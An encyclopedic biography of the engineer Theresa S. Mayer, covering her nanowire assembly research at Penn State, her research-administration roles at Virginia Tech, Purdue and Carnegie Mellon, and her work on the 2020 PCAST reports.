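# Theresa S. Mayer: nanoelectronics engineer and university research executive

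## What did Mayer study, and what did her Penn State laboratory build?

Theresa S. Mayer is an American electrical engineer who studies nanowires and how to position them on a chip. Nanowires are rods of metal or semiconductor, tens to hundreds of nanometres thick and usually a few micrometres long. Mayer spent more than twenty years at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) before she moved into university-wide research management. Since February 2023 she has been vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

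| Year | Institution | Degree or new post |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Virginia Tech | Bachelor's degree in electrical engineering |
| 1989 | Purdue University | Master's degree in electrical engineering |
| 1993 | Purdue University | Doctorate in electrical engineering |
| 1994 | Penn State | Assistant professor of electrical engineering |
| 1999 | Penn State | Associate professor |
| 2006 | Penn State | Full professor |
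| 2009 | Penn State | Also professor of materials science and engineering |
| 2012 | Penn State | Distinguished professor of electrical engineering |
| 2014 | Penn State | Associate dean for research and innovation in engineering |
| 2016 | Virginia Tech | Vice president for research and innovation |
| 2019 | Purdue University | Executive vice president for research and partnerships |
| 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | Vice president for research |

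A vice president for research oversees how a university wins, spends and accounts for outside research money. For *The Senior Research Officer* (2020), Rieger and Schonfeld interviewed 44 people who held such posts at American universities, including Mayer. The job typically covers grant funding, laboratory safety, research ethics and shared research facilities, and most holders report to the university's president. Mayer's post at Virginia Tech also covered industry partnerships and technology transfer (getting inventions out to companies), according to Purdue University's *ECE alumna Theresa Mayer named Purdue's executive vice president for research* (2019).

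Rieger and Schonfeld found two kinds of people in the job. Some are career administrators who move up through a series of posts, often at different universities, and rarely continue their own research. Others are professors who serve for a time out of duty and hope to return to the faculty. The interviews were anonymous, but Mayer's three universities in seven years look much more like the first pattern. Short stays are common, and slides from the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI, 2025) cite an earlier survey that put turnover at about four years.

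### Doctoral work on memory cells

Mayer wrote her doctoral thesis on computer memory, under her earlier name, Theresa Stellwag. Dynamic random-access memory stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, and the circuit writes or reads the bit through an adjacent access transistor. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to keep rewriting it. In cells made of gallium arsenide, a semiconductor used in some fast electronics, the charge lasted less than a minute at room temperature because it escaped through the transistor's gate.

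Stellwag, Cooper and Melloch (1992), in *A vertically integrated GaAs bipolar dynamic RAM cell*, eliminated that leak by using a bipolar transistor, which has no such gate, and merging it with the storage capacitor in one vertical structure. The new cell held its charge for 4.5 hours, about 1,000 times as long as the best cell of the older design.

Her thesis, *The design and development of a vertically integrated gallium arsenide bipolar dynamic memory*, written under the name Stellwag, identified what still limited the storage time. One cause was that depositing metal with an electron beam during manufacturing damaged the gallium arsenide underneath. Another was leakage along the exposed edges of the cell, which was several orders of magnitude worse on n-type surfaces (doped so that electrons carry the current) than on p-type ones. She also developed a cell with a more elaborate transistor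 to improve speed and power use, but it held its charge for only 30 seconds. The damage from metal deposition is an early example of a recurring problem in her later work, in which a step needed for one part of a device can spoil another part.

### Posts and honours at Penn State

Alongside her professorship, Mayer directed the Nanofabrication Laboratory of Penn State's Materials Research Institute. She was also Penn State's site director in the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure Network, a group of university fabrication facilities funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). According to *Theresa Stellwag Mayer*, a biography in IEEE Transactions on Nanotechnology, she was site director for ten years and led a research group in Penn State's NSF-funded materials centre for the same length of time. Neurotree, an online database of academic careers, lists a 2010 NSF grant, with Mayer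 as lead investigator, for an electron-beam instrument that could write nanoscale patterns on curved as well as flat surfaces.

Carnegie Mellon University lists the NSF CAREER award, a grant for promising early-career faculty, among Mayer's honours. The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, made her a fellow in 2017 for her work on directed assembly and on building nanomaterials into devices.

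Biographies of Mayer give different patent counts. Carnegie Mellon University lists eight, IEEE Transactions on Nanotechnology nine, ERVA's *Theresa S. Mayer* (from the Engineering Research Visioning Alliance, which she advises) ten, and Elsevier's *Theresa Mayer* twelve. Different publication dates may explain some of the variation. The counts of her publications are harder to reconcile. Carnegie Mellon University's "more than 350" includes invited talks and tutorials, while Elsevier's biography lists over 350 refereed publications alone. For the years up to her time at Virginia Tech, the IEEE journal's lower figure of more than 200 refereed articles and proceedings is safer.

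### Why lithography alone falls short

Chipmakers build circuits by lithography. They print a pattern on a wafer, add or etch away material, and repeat the process layer by layer. This places features very accurately, but Morrow, Li and colleagues (2009) explain in *Programmed Assembly of DNA-Coated Nanowire Devices* that each deposition step adds a single material, from a limited set, over the entire chip. A sensor with many different materials or biological molecules side by side would need many such steps, and the molecules would have to survive the heat and chemicals of every later step.

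In *Electric field assisted assembly process*, a patent first filed in June 1999, Jackson and Mayer describe a drawback in each of the other methods engineers had for combining materials. Growing a second semiconductor on finished silicon produces inferior devices because the two crystals have different atomic spacing and respond differently to heat. Picking up finished devices and soldering them down one at a time is slow and expensive. Letting parts float into matching holes in the wafer avoids this handling but requires etching every part into a trapezoid first.

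In directed assembly, engineers make the parts away from the chip, under whatever conditions suit the parts, and then use fields, chemistry or surface patterns to bring many of them into place at once. Thomas Jackson and Mayer, both at Penn State, used electric fields in work funded by the Office of Naval Research.

### How the electric field moves a wire

*Electric field assisted nanoparticle assembly* (2001) describes making the wires by electroplating metal into the pores of a membrane, dissolving the membrane, and suspending the freed wires in a fluid. The method yields roughly one to ten billion wires even at laboratory scale.

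A drop of this suspension then goes onto a chip with pairs of metal electrodes, and an alternating voltage across the electrodes creates an electric field in the liquid. The field pushes charge inside each wire towards the ends, making one end positive and the other negative, which is called an induced dipole. In a uniform field the pulls on the two ends would cancel, but near an electrode's edge the field changes over a short distance, so the end in the stronger field is pulled harder and the wire drifts that way. This motion, called dielectrophoresis, keeps its direction when the voltage reverses because the charges in the wire also swap ends.

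Motayed, He and colleagues (2007), in *Simple model for dielectrophoretic alignment of gallium nitride nanowires*, give the average force on a long, thin cylinder:

F = (π/6) · r² · l · εₘ · Re(k) · ∇|E|²

Here r is the wire's radius and l its length. The symbol εₘ is the permittivity of the liquid, a measure of how strongly it polarises in a field. E is the root-mean-square field, and ∇|E|² describes how steeply the square of that field changes from place to place. The factor k compares the wire (p) with the liquid (m):

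k = (εₚ* − εₘ*) / εₘ*, with ε* = ε − iσ/ω

In the second expression, σ is conductivity and ω is the angular frequency of the voltage, so k depends on how well each material conducts as well as how well it polarises. The wire moves towards the stronger field if Re(k), the real part of k, is positive, and away from it if Re(k) is negative.

The force on a wire is proportional to its length and to the square of its radius. In the same field, the force on a gold wire 350 nanometres in diameter is therefore 25 times the force on a 70-nanometre gold wire of the same length. The force is also proportional to the square of the field, so matching it on the thinner wire would take five times the voltage.

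The formula is a rough guide in practice. In *Selective Manipulation of ZnO Nanowires by Controlled Dielectrophoretic Force*, Tao, Liu and Li (2011) point out that it assumes the wire lies along the field and the field hardly varies around the wire. The second assumption does not hold for a wire about as long as the gap it has to bridge. They divided the wire into ten short pieces, calculated the force on each and added the results. For zinc oxide wires 2 to 3 micrometres long, they calculated forces between about 0.5 and 3.6 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton), with the larger forces nearer the electrodes.

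Jackson and Mayer also distinguish the wire's approach from its final alignment. Dielectrophoresis brings the wire in from a distance, and a stronger short-range force between its tips and the electrodes then pulls it into line across the gap. In their tests, no wires aligned below 25 volts. As the voltage rose from 25 to 70 volts, the time to align fell from nine seconds to five. But the wires landed at random places along the electrodes, so the method was little use for connecting a particular wire to a particular transistor.

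They fixed this by adding small metal pads, 4 micrometres square and electrically isolated, above the electrodes. The pads concentrate the field in the gaps between them, and at 20 volts single wires settled across alternate pairs. Once a wire bridges a pair, the field there collapses and no longer attracts other wires. Above 25 volts, extra wires began to land at random again.

### From single wires to arrays

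Smith, Nordquist and colleagues described the method in an August 2000 journal paper, *Electric-field assisted assembly and alignment of metallic nanowires*. Jackson, Mayer and the chemist Thomas Mallouk were among the seven authors. The team used the method to position individual gold wires between two electrodes and measure them quickly. Wires 350 nanometres thick had a resistivity of about 2.9 millionths of an ohm-centimetre, compared with about 4.5 for wires 70 nanometres thick, so the metal in the thinner wires conducted noticeably worse. The method was already useful for measurement but still far from producing a circuit, which needs many wires in known places.

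By 2008 the group could make arrays of more than 2,000 nanowires on a chip, each fixed at one end and free to vibrate (Li, Bhiladvala and colleagues, *Bottom-up assembly of large-area nanowire resonator arrays*, 2008). Such a resonator can in principle weigh molecules, because anything that sticks to the wire lowers its frequency. The team patterned small wells in a polymer layer above the electrodes and used an electric field to draw wires into them. As the liquid evaporated, capillary forces held the wires in the wells. The researchers then plated a metal clamp around one end of each wire and dissolved the polymer, which removed any misplaced wires.

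About 80% of the sites ended up with one well-aligned wire, and the rest were mostly empty or held several. Silicon wires reached a Q-factor of about 4,500 in vacuum and rhodium wires about 1,150. A high Q means that the vibration loses little energy per cycle, which makes small changes in frequency easier to detect. At atmospheric pressure, the Q-factors of the two wires the team tested fell to 18 for silicon and 210 for rhodium, a serious limit for a sensor meant to work outside a vacuum chamber.

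The team also coated some wires with probe molecules that recognise genetic sequences from hepatitis B or C, and showed that the probes still bound selectively to their targets after assembly. They detected the binding with a fluorescent dye, not by weighing the target with the resonators.

Mingwei Li and Mayer were in electrical engineering, Rustom Bhiladvala worked there and in the Materials Research Institute, Christine Keating and two others were in chemistry, and Joan Redwing and Kok-Keong Lew were in materials science. These affiliations suggest that Mayer's group handled the assembly and the devices, Keating's handled the probe chemistry, and Redwing's supplied the silicon wires, though the paper does not explicitly credit each group's work.

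Morrow and colleagues, again with Mayer and Keating as senior authors, then put different wires in different places on one chip. They prepared three batches of wires, each with its own DNA sequence. They switched on the field in one column of wells, injected the first batch, and repeated this for the second and third columns. Wires reached the wells in under a minute. Mayer told Physics World, in *Nanowires are guided around chips*, that they controlled the position of each type "by where we apply the alternating voltage".

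Of Morrow and colleagues' 750 sites, 71% held a single wire, 19% were empty and 9% held more than one of the same type. At most 1% of the wires went to the wrong column. The wires were therefore sorted very accurately, but more than a quarter of the sites were still empty or held too many wires. The team again detected the DNA by fluorescence and still only planned to detect it electrically on the chip. Two years later, in the conference talk *Adding New Capabilities to Silicon CMOS via Deterministic Nanowire Assembly*, Mayer, Li and colleagues (2011) reported yields above 90% and about 40 times as many devices per square centimetre, with mismatches still below 1%.

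Besides nanowires, Mayer worked on an infrared metamaterial, a surface whose fine structure determines how it handles light. Bossard, Lin and colleagues (2014), a Penn State team that included Douglas Werner and Mayer, designed and tested it. It absorbed on average more than 98% of light at wavelengths from 1.77 to 4.81 micrometres, arriving at up to 45 degrees from the perpendicular. Covering such a wide band is the difficult part. The team made the metamaterial at Penn State's site in the national nanotechnology network.

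### Has directed assembly reached manufacturing?

There is no good evidence that factories use Mayer's method to make chips. In Today's Medical Developments' *Tiny Wire Assembly Technique* (2008), she acknowledged that devices built this way still needed "properties that match what we can now make" by ordinary fabrication. By 2014 her pitch had shifted to adding to silicon circuits. In *Adding New Functionalities to CMOS Integrated Circuits Via Directed Self-Assembly* (Mayer, 2014), she proposed placing nanowire sensors and sheets of other electronic materials onto them.

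Invent Penn State's *Bottom-Up Assembly of Structures on a Substrate*, an undated licensing page for a patent by Mayer and Keating, mentions prototype devices and an ongoing search for licensees. It rates the technology at readiness level 4 to 7, on a scale where 9 usually means proven in use. Mayer's earlier patent with Jackson has expired. A later modelling paper by another group, *A 3D nanoelectrokinetic model for predictive assembly of nanowire arrays*, calls assembly with electrically isolated electrodes, much like the pads in the Jackson patent, "a promising avenue" for silicon chips. That wording suggests the method was not yet a standard factory process.

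Carnegie Mellon University credits Mayer with several co-inventions that became commercial products, and ERVA also mentions military systems. Neither names a product or a company, so it is unclear whether any of the inventions used directed assembly.

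## What did she do as head of research at three universities?

Virginia Tech, Purdue and Carnegie Mellon each spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research. Other people proposed and carried out that research, so Mayer's contribution is easiest to see in the offices, plans and partnerships she worked on.

### Virginia Tech, 2016 to 2019

Mayer started as head of research at Virginia Tech on 18 January 2016. Dennis Dean, who directed the university's life science institute, had been interim head for a year. When Virginia Tech (2015) announced her appointment, it reported research spending of $513.1 million for fiscal year 2014, which ranked it 39th in the country.

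One of her early projects was a single point of contact for companies. A company that wanted to sponsor research, recruit students and donate money had to approach a separate university office for each. In Augusta Free Press' *Virginia Tech launching business engagement center*, Mayer said industry strongly preferred "an easier, one-stop process". The new centre's director would report to both her and the vice president in charge of fundraising. The university had also signed agreements with Facebook and Lockheed Martin that made joint research projects simpler to set up.

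A similar centre had opened earlier at the University of Michigan's engineering college, where corporate giving rose 40% over the next five years. That figure came from Daryl Weinert, who helped establish the Michigan centre and later preceded Mayer on an interim basis at Carnegie Mellon. It covers one college and has no comparison group, so the centre may not have caused the rise.

Virginia Tech opened its version, Link, in 2018 and then combined it with its patent licensing and start-up support. Augusta Free Press' *Growth in partnerships, startups fueled by Link, License, Launch* lists the combined team's results for 2019: 20 new licences, six start-ups and 148 invention disclosures (researchers' reports of possible inventions). Patent awards rose 96% on fiscal 2018 and utility patent filings rose 46%. The filings are the better guide to the team's work, because patents usually take years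 to be granted and many of the awards must have come from earlier applications. Neither figure measures whether anyone used the inventions.

Mayer also expanded her office. In 2018 she hired Laurel Miner, a former federal science official, as chief of staff to help plan for "the next doubling" of the university's research, according to Virginia Tech's *Laurel Miner joins Office of the Vice President for Research and Innovation* (2018). In the same period, the office added a division for research integrity and compliance, and Brandy Salmon joined as associate vice president for innovation and partnerships.

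### The Commonwealth Cyber Initiative

Mayer's clearest personal role at Virginia Tech was in planning the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, a state-funded network for cybersecurity research and training. Virginia put $25 million into it in the 2018–20 state budget and required Virginia Tech to write the plan. Mayer chaired the executive committee (Virginia Tech, 2018), and Miner coordinated the work from Mayer's office. More than 80 people from about 50 universities, companies and public bodies took part over five months.

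The state had already decided the main split of the money. Up to $10 million would establish a Virginia Tech-led hub in Northern Virginia. Public universities across the state could apply for another $10 million in matching funds to recruit faculty, and $5 million would pay for renovations, space and equipment.

In the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's blueprint, the planners mainly argued that the local cybersecurity industry depended too heavily on one customer, the federal government. Of 858 cybersecurity companies in the Washington region, more than half served only the federal government and 6.4% served only commercial clients. Just 5% concentrated on products. Most of the rest sold services, which can grow only as fast as a company can hire trained staff. The planners therefore wanted research on the security of cyber-physical systems (machines and infrastructure controlled by computers),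 which could lead to products for commercial buyers.

They also replaced the "spokes" in the original design with regional nodes, each led by a university or college. They thought $25 million was enough only to seed the project, so they recommended a further $40 million up front and $28 million a year after that.

A state investment committee accepted the blueprint in December 2018, according to Virginia Tech's *Plan for Commonwealth Cyber Initiative approved, moving forward* (2018). The Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *History* records that the committee certified four regional nodes the following June. Mayer left a few weeks later. The network had 46 member institutions by the time of its annual report (Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, 2024). Mayer led its planning, but other people have run it.

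Mayer's part in the Innovation Campus, Virginia Tech's development in the Washington area, is much less clear. Virginia Tech's *Brandy Salmon* calls Salmon "a key figure" in the project and says she was its managing director. Salmon worked in Mayer's office, which suggests that Mayer had some involvement but does not establish what her role was.

Mayer resigned to go to Purdue, and G. Don Taylor took over as interim vice president on 15 July 2019, according to Virginia Tech's *G. Don Taylor named interim vice president for research and innovation* (2019).

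### Purdue, 2019 to 2023

Mayer started at Purdue on 1 August 2019, succeeding Suresh Garimella, who had left to become president of the University of Vermont. Purdue reported that its research awards had already risen from $319 million in 2013 to a record $454 million in 2018. The university was also strong in aerospace and chips before she arrived. It had partnerships with Rolls-Royce and GE Aviation, and the Semiconductor Research Corporation had recently chosen it for a national centre on brain-inspired computing.

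The pandemic disrupted university research within her first year. She testified about it to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 9 September 2020, and began by thanking members for the relief money Congress had already provided (Mayer, 2020, *The Impact of the COVID-19 Crisis on University Research*). Schwarber (2020), who covered the hearing for the American Institute of Physics in *Universities Make Case for Pandemic Relief Funds*, reported Mayer's warning that research projects faced continuing losses. The witnesses also praised a bill to authorise $26 billion in emergency funding for science agencies, according to COSSA's *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on the Impact of COVID-19*. The research heads among them represented institutions that stood to benefit. Mayer also sat on the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology during this period.

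In 2021 Purdue founded the Purdue Applied Research Institute, a nonprofit arm for applied work on national, economic and food security. In a farewell message, *Theresa Mayer appointed Carnegie Mellon vice president for research*, Karen Plaut, who followed Mayer as head of research, thanked her for "the foundation she built" for the institute. The credit is plausible given Mayer's job, though praise is normal in a farewell message. The institute was still young when Mayer left. It hired its first chief executive, the former defence official Mark Lewis, in April of that year, according to Purdue's *Mark Lewis named inaugural CEO of Purdue Applied Research Institute*.

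The best-known semiconductor announcement of her time at Purdue is harder to connect to her. In 2022 the chipmaker SkyWater announced plans for a $1.8 billion factory in a business district beside the campus, and the Purdue Research Foundation listed the plan among the year's milestones. A decision of that size depends on much more than a university's research office.

### How large was Purdue's research operation?

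Biographies and announcements put the research Mayer oversaw at Purdue at $660 million, $670 million or $780 million. The best check is an annual survey of what universities spend on research, run by NSF's statistical arm. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, Purdue's main campus has these totals:

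| Fiscal year | Purdue's research spending |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $663.9 million |
| 2020 | $687.1 million |
| 2021 | $679.5 million |
| 2022 | $754.6 million |
| 2023 | $844.6 million |

The $660 million figure fits fiscal 2019, which ended just before she arrived. ERVA's $670 million probably refers to 2019 or 2021, since it falls between the figures for those years. No year matches the $780 million in Carnegie Mellon University's *Announcing CMU's New Vice President for Research* (2023). Mayer left halfway through fiscal 2023, so that figure may be an estimate for a year still in progress, or Purdue may have counted its research differently.

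None of these numbers can be compared with the $454 million in awards for 2018. Awards are new commitments from sponsors, often for several years of work. The survey covers money spent in a single year and includes the university's own funds.

### Carnegie Mellon, since 2023

Mayer started as vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon on 1 February 2023, and the university still listed her in that role in early December 2026. She reports to the president, Farnam Jahanian. Michael McQuade held the job until he retired in June 2021, and Weinert then filled it alongside his work as vice president for operations.

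Jahanian's announcement listed the units that would report to her office:

- The Center for Technology Transfer and Enterprise Creation.
- Three offices for sponsored programmes, research systems and operations, and research integrity and compliance.
- Government Relations.
- The Swartz Center for Entrepreneurship and the Center for Business Engagement.
- The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre for software and cybersecurity.

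*Dr. Theresa Mayer*, a speaker biography from the National Defense Industrial Association, describes a slightly narrower job, in which she shares oversight of the entrepreneurship and business centres. Both descriptions include Government Relations, which became an important responsibility in 2025, when federal agencies tried to cut what they pay towards universities' overheads.

These payments, officially for "facilities and administrative" costs, cover things that many projects share, such as laboratory buildings and the staff who manage grants. Each university negotiates a rate with the government. At a rate of 50%, a grant with $100,000 of eligible direct costs brings in another $50,000 for overheads. At 15% it brings in $15,000, and the university has to make up the difference or cut the services, several of which are in Mayer's office.

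The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced a 15% cap in February 2025. Mayer and the provost, James Garrett, wrote to Carnegie Mellon's researchers that the cap would lower the university's rate. Carnegie Mellon and 12 other universities joined a lawsuit led by the Association of American Universities, and the attorneys general of 22 states brought a separate case.

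The university sued again when NSF adopted a similar cap, as Jahanian announced in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Response to Federal F&A Cap for NSF* (2025). Federal judge Indira Talwani ruled for the universities on 20 June in her *Final Judgment* (2025). University associations and 12 institutions challenged a third cap days after the Department of Defense issued it. They argued that the sudden cut broke federal regulations, according to the American Council on Education's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2025).

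The universities won all three disputes. By April 2026 the Defense Department was contesting only the winning side's legal fees, Law360 reported. *Academic Group Fights Feds' Bid For Lawsuit Funding Info* (Muyskens, 2026) described a similar argument over fees after the NIH cap was defeated. Carnegie Mellon was a plaintiff in the NIH and NSF cases, but Jahanian, not Mayer, announced the NSF suit. Her documented part is the message to researchers, though her responsibility for Government Relations makes a larger role likely.

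These rulings protect the overhead rate on each grant, but not the number of grants the government will fund. In June 2026 Jahanian told *Scientific American* that federal research funding was "facing serious cuts". Carnegie Mellon is heavily exposed because the federal government provided $280 million of the $505 million it spent on research in fiscal 2024. The university itself provided $125 million and business $59 million, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The survey results stop at that year, so they don't cover the effects of the later cuts.

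Outside the university, Mayer is on the board of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, according to its profile *Dr. Theresa S. Mayer*. UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies safety, also has a profile of her, *Theresa Mayer*, but it does not specify her role there.

### How much of the growth was hers?

Carnegie Mellon University's *Theresa Mayer Named Vice President for Research* credits her leadership at Purdue with "record growth in external funding" and a much wider mix of sponsors. But university research spending nationwide has risen every year since fiscal 2000, as Conor Gowder notes for the policy group SSTI, so even a typical university can expect to set records often. A better test is whether research at her universities grew faster than at others.

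The table compares the last full fiscal year before she arrived at each university with the last full year she served, or with 2024 for Carnegie Mellon. The federal columns come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures at institutions*. Inflation accounts for part of every increase.

| University | Fiscal years | Growth in total spending | All universities | Growth in federally funded spending | All universities |
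|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech | 2015–2019 | 7.5% | 21.8% | 6.9% | 17.5% |
| Purdue | 2019–2022 | 13.7% | 17.0% | 41.3% | 21.4% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 2022–2024 | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.1% | 19.8% |

Total research spending at all three universities grew more slowly than the national total. The gap was widest at Virginia Tech, where spending would have taken almost 40 years to double at that pace. At Carnegie Mellon, federally funded spending was flat in fiscal 2024, before the disputes of 2025.

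Purdue's federally funded research is the exception, and it supports a good part of the university's claim. It grew from $250 million to $353 million, about twice as fast as the national figure. Spending from all other sources fell slightly over the same three years, from $414 million to $402 million, so the federal share rose from 38% to 47%. This fits poorly with the claim of a wider mix of sponsors. Purdue may well have won money from more federal agencies, but it became more dependent on the federal government.

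Even the strong federal result is only partly Mayer's doing. Professors write most of the proposals, and universities spend a grant over several years, so some of the money Purdue spent in 2020 and 2021 came from awards won under Garimella. Because of the same delay, spending during her tenure could understate her success. Purdue's total rose another 23% between fiscal 2022 and 2024, slightly faster than the national 20%, and some of that money probably came from grants won while she was there. Virginia Tech had no such late improvement. Its total grew 9% in the three years after she left, while the national total grew 17%.

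A head of research has more direct control over how the university negotiates with companies, checks compliance and organises large joint bids. Mayer can reasonably take credit for such changes, including the business centre and the cyber blueprint at Virginia Tech. It is unknown how much extra research they produced.

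## What did she do on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology?

During her first year at Purdue, Mayer joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly outside experts who advise the US president on science, technology, education and innovation policy. Its members study a question, usually in subcommittees, and vote on a report, but the president, federal agencies and Congress decide whether to act on it.

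George H. W. Bush set up the first council in 1990 (Thomas, 2020, *White House Revives Science and Technology Council*). The council had been dormant for more than 33 months when Donald Trump re-established it by executive order on 22 October 2019. Kelvin Droegemeier, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, chaired it. The first seven members besides him were six people from industry and one university professor, according to Eos, a science news magazine.

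The council's job was to give independent advice, but the White House had a large say in what it worked on. Schwarber (2020) writes in *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur ‘Industries of the Future’* that Droegemeier requested the council's first major report at its opening meeting. The White House was already using the label "Industries of the Future" for AI, quantum information science, advanced manufacturing, advanced communications and biotechnology.

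### Her appointment

The White House announced on 28 January 2020 that Trump intended to appoint Mayer and Hussein Tawbi, a cancer researcher in Texas, to the council. In Purdue University's *Mayer to be appointed to President's Council of Advisors* (2020), she called the selection "a tremendous honor". She said the country had driven major advances in AI, microelectronics, hypersonic flight and quantum information science, and that Purdue excelled in these fields. "It is incumbent on us to remain a global leader in these areas," she said. Her list followed Purdue's strengths more closely than the White House's list, which did not include microelectronics or hypersonics.

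She attended the council's next meeting, on 3 and 4 February, but only as a nominee. PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting* (2020) records that Droegemeier invited her and Tawbi to introduce themselves. Both took the oath in the next few months and attended their first meeting as members on 30 June.

### Which recommendations did she work on?

PCAST divided the report among three subcommittees. Mayer sat on the one for national laboratories, which proposed a new kind of research institute. Darío Gil, the head of IBM Research, led the one that drafted the recommendations on AI and quantum technology, and Cathy Bessant of Bank of America led the one on education and the workforce.

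The laboratories subcommittee's slides, PCAST's *New Models of Engagement for National Laboratories* (2020), list four members. A. N. Sreeram of the chemical company Dow was chair, and the others were Mayer, Shane Wall of the computer company HP, and Shannon Blunt, an engineering professor at the University of Kansas. Mayer was the only one who ran a university's research office. She had dealt with some of the same problems at Virginia Tech while working to make it easier for companies to sponsor research.

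The outline of the subcommittee's proposal predated Mayer's membership. At the February meeting, Blunt, Sreeram and Wall suggested one national laboratory for advanced manufacturing and another for biotechnology. By June these had become the two "flagship" institutes described below. Mayer could have shaped the details during those months, but she probably did not originate the idea.

According to PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting* (2020) for 30 June, Mayer said that nothing was more important to the nation than building the future workforce, and that it was critical to engage underrepresented groups. She said universities had difficulty recruiting and keeping the best faculty, especially in computer science. To address this, she proposed finding more flexible ways of teaching and seeking help from other sectors in training people.

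Her concern matched a recommendation already in the draft, where Gil's subcommittee had proposed incentives to recruit and retain AI faculty. Schwarber notes that PCAST called it critically important to remain attractive to highly skilled people but proposed no specific steps to draw foreign students and scholars.

### The June 2020 report

PCAST unanimously adopted *Recommendations for Strengthening American Leadership in Industries of the Future* at the end of that meeting. The largest request in it was for more AI research money. The minutes give the target as a tenfold increase in non-defence AI research over ten years, "to $1 billion per year", but that figure must be a mistake. The federal government had already spent $1.1 billion on this research in 2019 (OSTP, 2022), so a tenfold increase would mean at least $10 billion a year by about 2030.

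The council also wanted NSF, which was already planning six AI institutes, to establish at least one in every state. It estimated the cost at $1 billion over five years, or about $20 million per institute. The institutes would form national consortia to share data, computing power and good practice.

Other AI proposals were for infrastructure and standards. Companies would pledge support for national testbeds, and federal agencies would curate large datasets for AI research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could lead work on an "AI maturity model", a framework for assessing the technology and regulating it precisely. The framework would include standards for trustworthy AI, covering fairness, explainability, security, reproducibility and transparency.

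PCAST also proposed using AI to speed up science. In its "Accelerated Discovery Workflow", AI would first search existing knowledge, then researchers would run simulations on classical or quantum computers, and finally AI models would help generate and test new candidates. The council suggested trying the workflow in the new institutes.

For workers, PCAST proposed 50 "STEM Retraining Boards" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Each would receive up to $1 million to connect people with courses, certificates and jobs. Together, the boards were supposed to bring "millions of Americans" without technical backgrounds into STEM jobs by 2025. Even for two million people, the initial grants would come to no more than $25 per person. The boards would mostly direct people to training that others paid for, but the grants still look far too small for the target.

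### The Industries of the Future Institutes

The laboratories subcommittee started with the view that American national laboratories invent a great deal but struggle to turn inventions into products at scale. It blamed administrative work and long-standing barriers between sectors. Sreeram also told the June meeting that universities tend to aim for publications and companies for patents, though both kinds of institution produce publications and patents.

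The subcommittee proposed Industries of the Future Institutes, each of which would bring together several hundred to a few thousand researchers from companies, universities, national laboratories and nonprofits. They would work on at least two of the five industries at once, on projects ranging from basic research to commercial products. The council modelled the institutes on Bell Laboratories, the telephone company laboratory whose scientists invented the transistor, but it argued that no single organisation could now carry the risk of research on that scale.

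Schwarber compares the proposal to the "Alpha Institutes" that Droegemeier, the council's chair, had suggested in 2019. So Droegemeier and the three earlier members of the subcommittee had a claim to the idea before Mayer arrived.

PCAST wanted to start with two flagships:

- **AI and advanced manufacturing.** Researchers would use AI to generate and compare designs for products. They would also develop "digital twins", computer models of whole factories that let a company predict failures before they happen. With 3D printing, a factory could then make customised parts on demand.
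- **AI and biotechnology.** Researchers would study how cells work and how diseases spread, and use AI to find treatments and vaccines faster. The subcommittee also expected benefits for food security and the environment.

Intellectual property terms, which determine who owns an invention, who may use it and who shares the income, were central to the plan. If a university, a national laboratory and two companies work together, all four have to agree on the terms, and a company might not invest until it knows what rights it will get. In June the subcommittee recommended that the government work out terms with industry and test them in the institutes. It wanted terms that would attract all the sectors, but it did not specify them.

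### How the plan changed by January 2021

PCAST spent the second half of 2020 on a fuller design for the institutes, which it published in January 2021. According to PCAST's *Summary of the Public Meeting* (2020), Mayer opened the session on the institutes on 18 December and explained why the country needed them, what their goals would be and how they would differ from existing research organisations. She argued that they needed little regulation, freedom for researchers to change direction, and core partners from every sector.

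Dorota Grejner-Brzezinska, an engineering professor at Ohio State University, then presented the governance, funding and intellectual property plans. Emily Rinko, from a subcommittee of students and early-career researchers, covered mentoring. The council approved the report unanimously. Mayer's place in the presentation suggests she was one of the main contributors to this version, but the minutes do not identify who wrote it.

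The accompanying slides, PCAST's *Industries of the Future Institutes* (2020), describe the institutes' organisation in much more detail than the June proposal. Each institute would have its own board and a full-time executive director, and the sectors would ideally share its oversight equally. A national office would connect the institutes. In June PCAST had wanted the Department of Energy to administer them, but the December slides give the department no such role.

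The council thought a limited liability company was probably the best legal form for an institute. It could then take money from its partners, earn licence fees and pass benefits back to the participants. The institute could also set up a charity alongside the company. Several federal agencies would provide the seed money, and the other partners would provide most of the funding over time.

On intellectual property, PCAST now proposed a master agreement that each institute could adapt. It wanted stronger protection for AI software and other AI-related assets but also easy sharing within the institute, aims that are in tension. Its most concrete answer was to have a neutral third party hold complex datasets, so that companies could contribute data without revealing secrets to competitors. The slides still contain no rule for who would own a joint invention, the question partners would be most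 likely to dispute.

The funding plan has a similar weakness. PCAST expected partners outside the federal government to provide most of the money eventually. But companies have the least reason to pay for basic research, which PCAST described as high-risk because nobody knows what practical use it will have.

Some evidence suggests that partners will pay for work closer to their business. The Department of Defense put $87 million into BioMADE, a biological manufacturing institute it created in 2020, and companies, universities and other non-federal partners committed $187 million, according to OSTP. NSF's national nanotechnology facilities, successors to the network in which Mayer had run Penn State's site, collected nearly $30 million a year in user fees, compared with about $16 million from NSF. Neither case shows that companies would fund open-ended research for decades, because BioMADE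 focuses on manufacturing and the user fees paid for the use of equipment.

PCAST presented its design as a starting point. The next steps on the slides were a possible public request for information, discussions with research associations and town hall meetings. The council had not chosen sites or partners and had very little time left to do so under the same administration.

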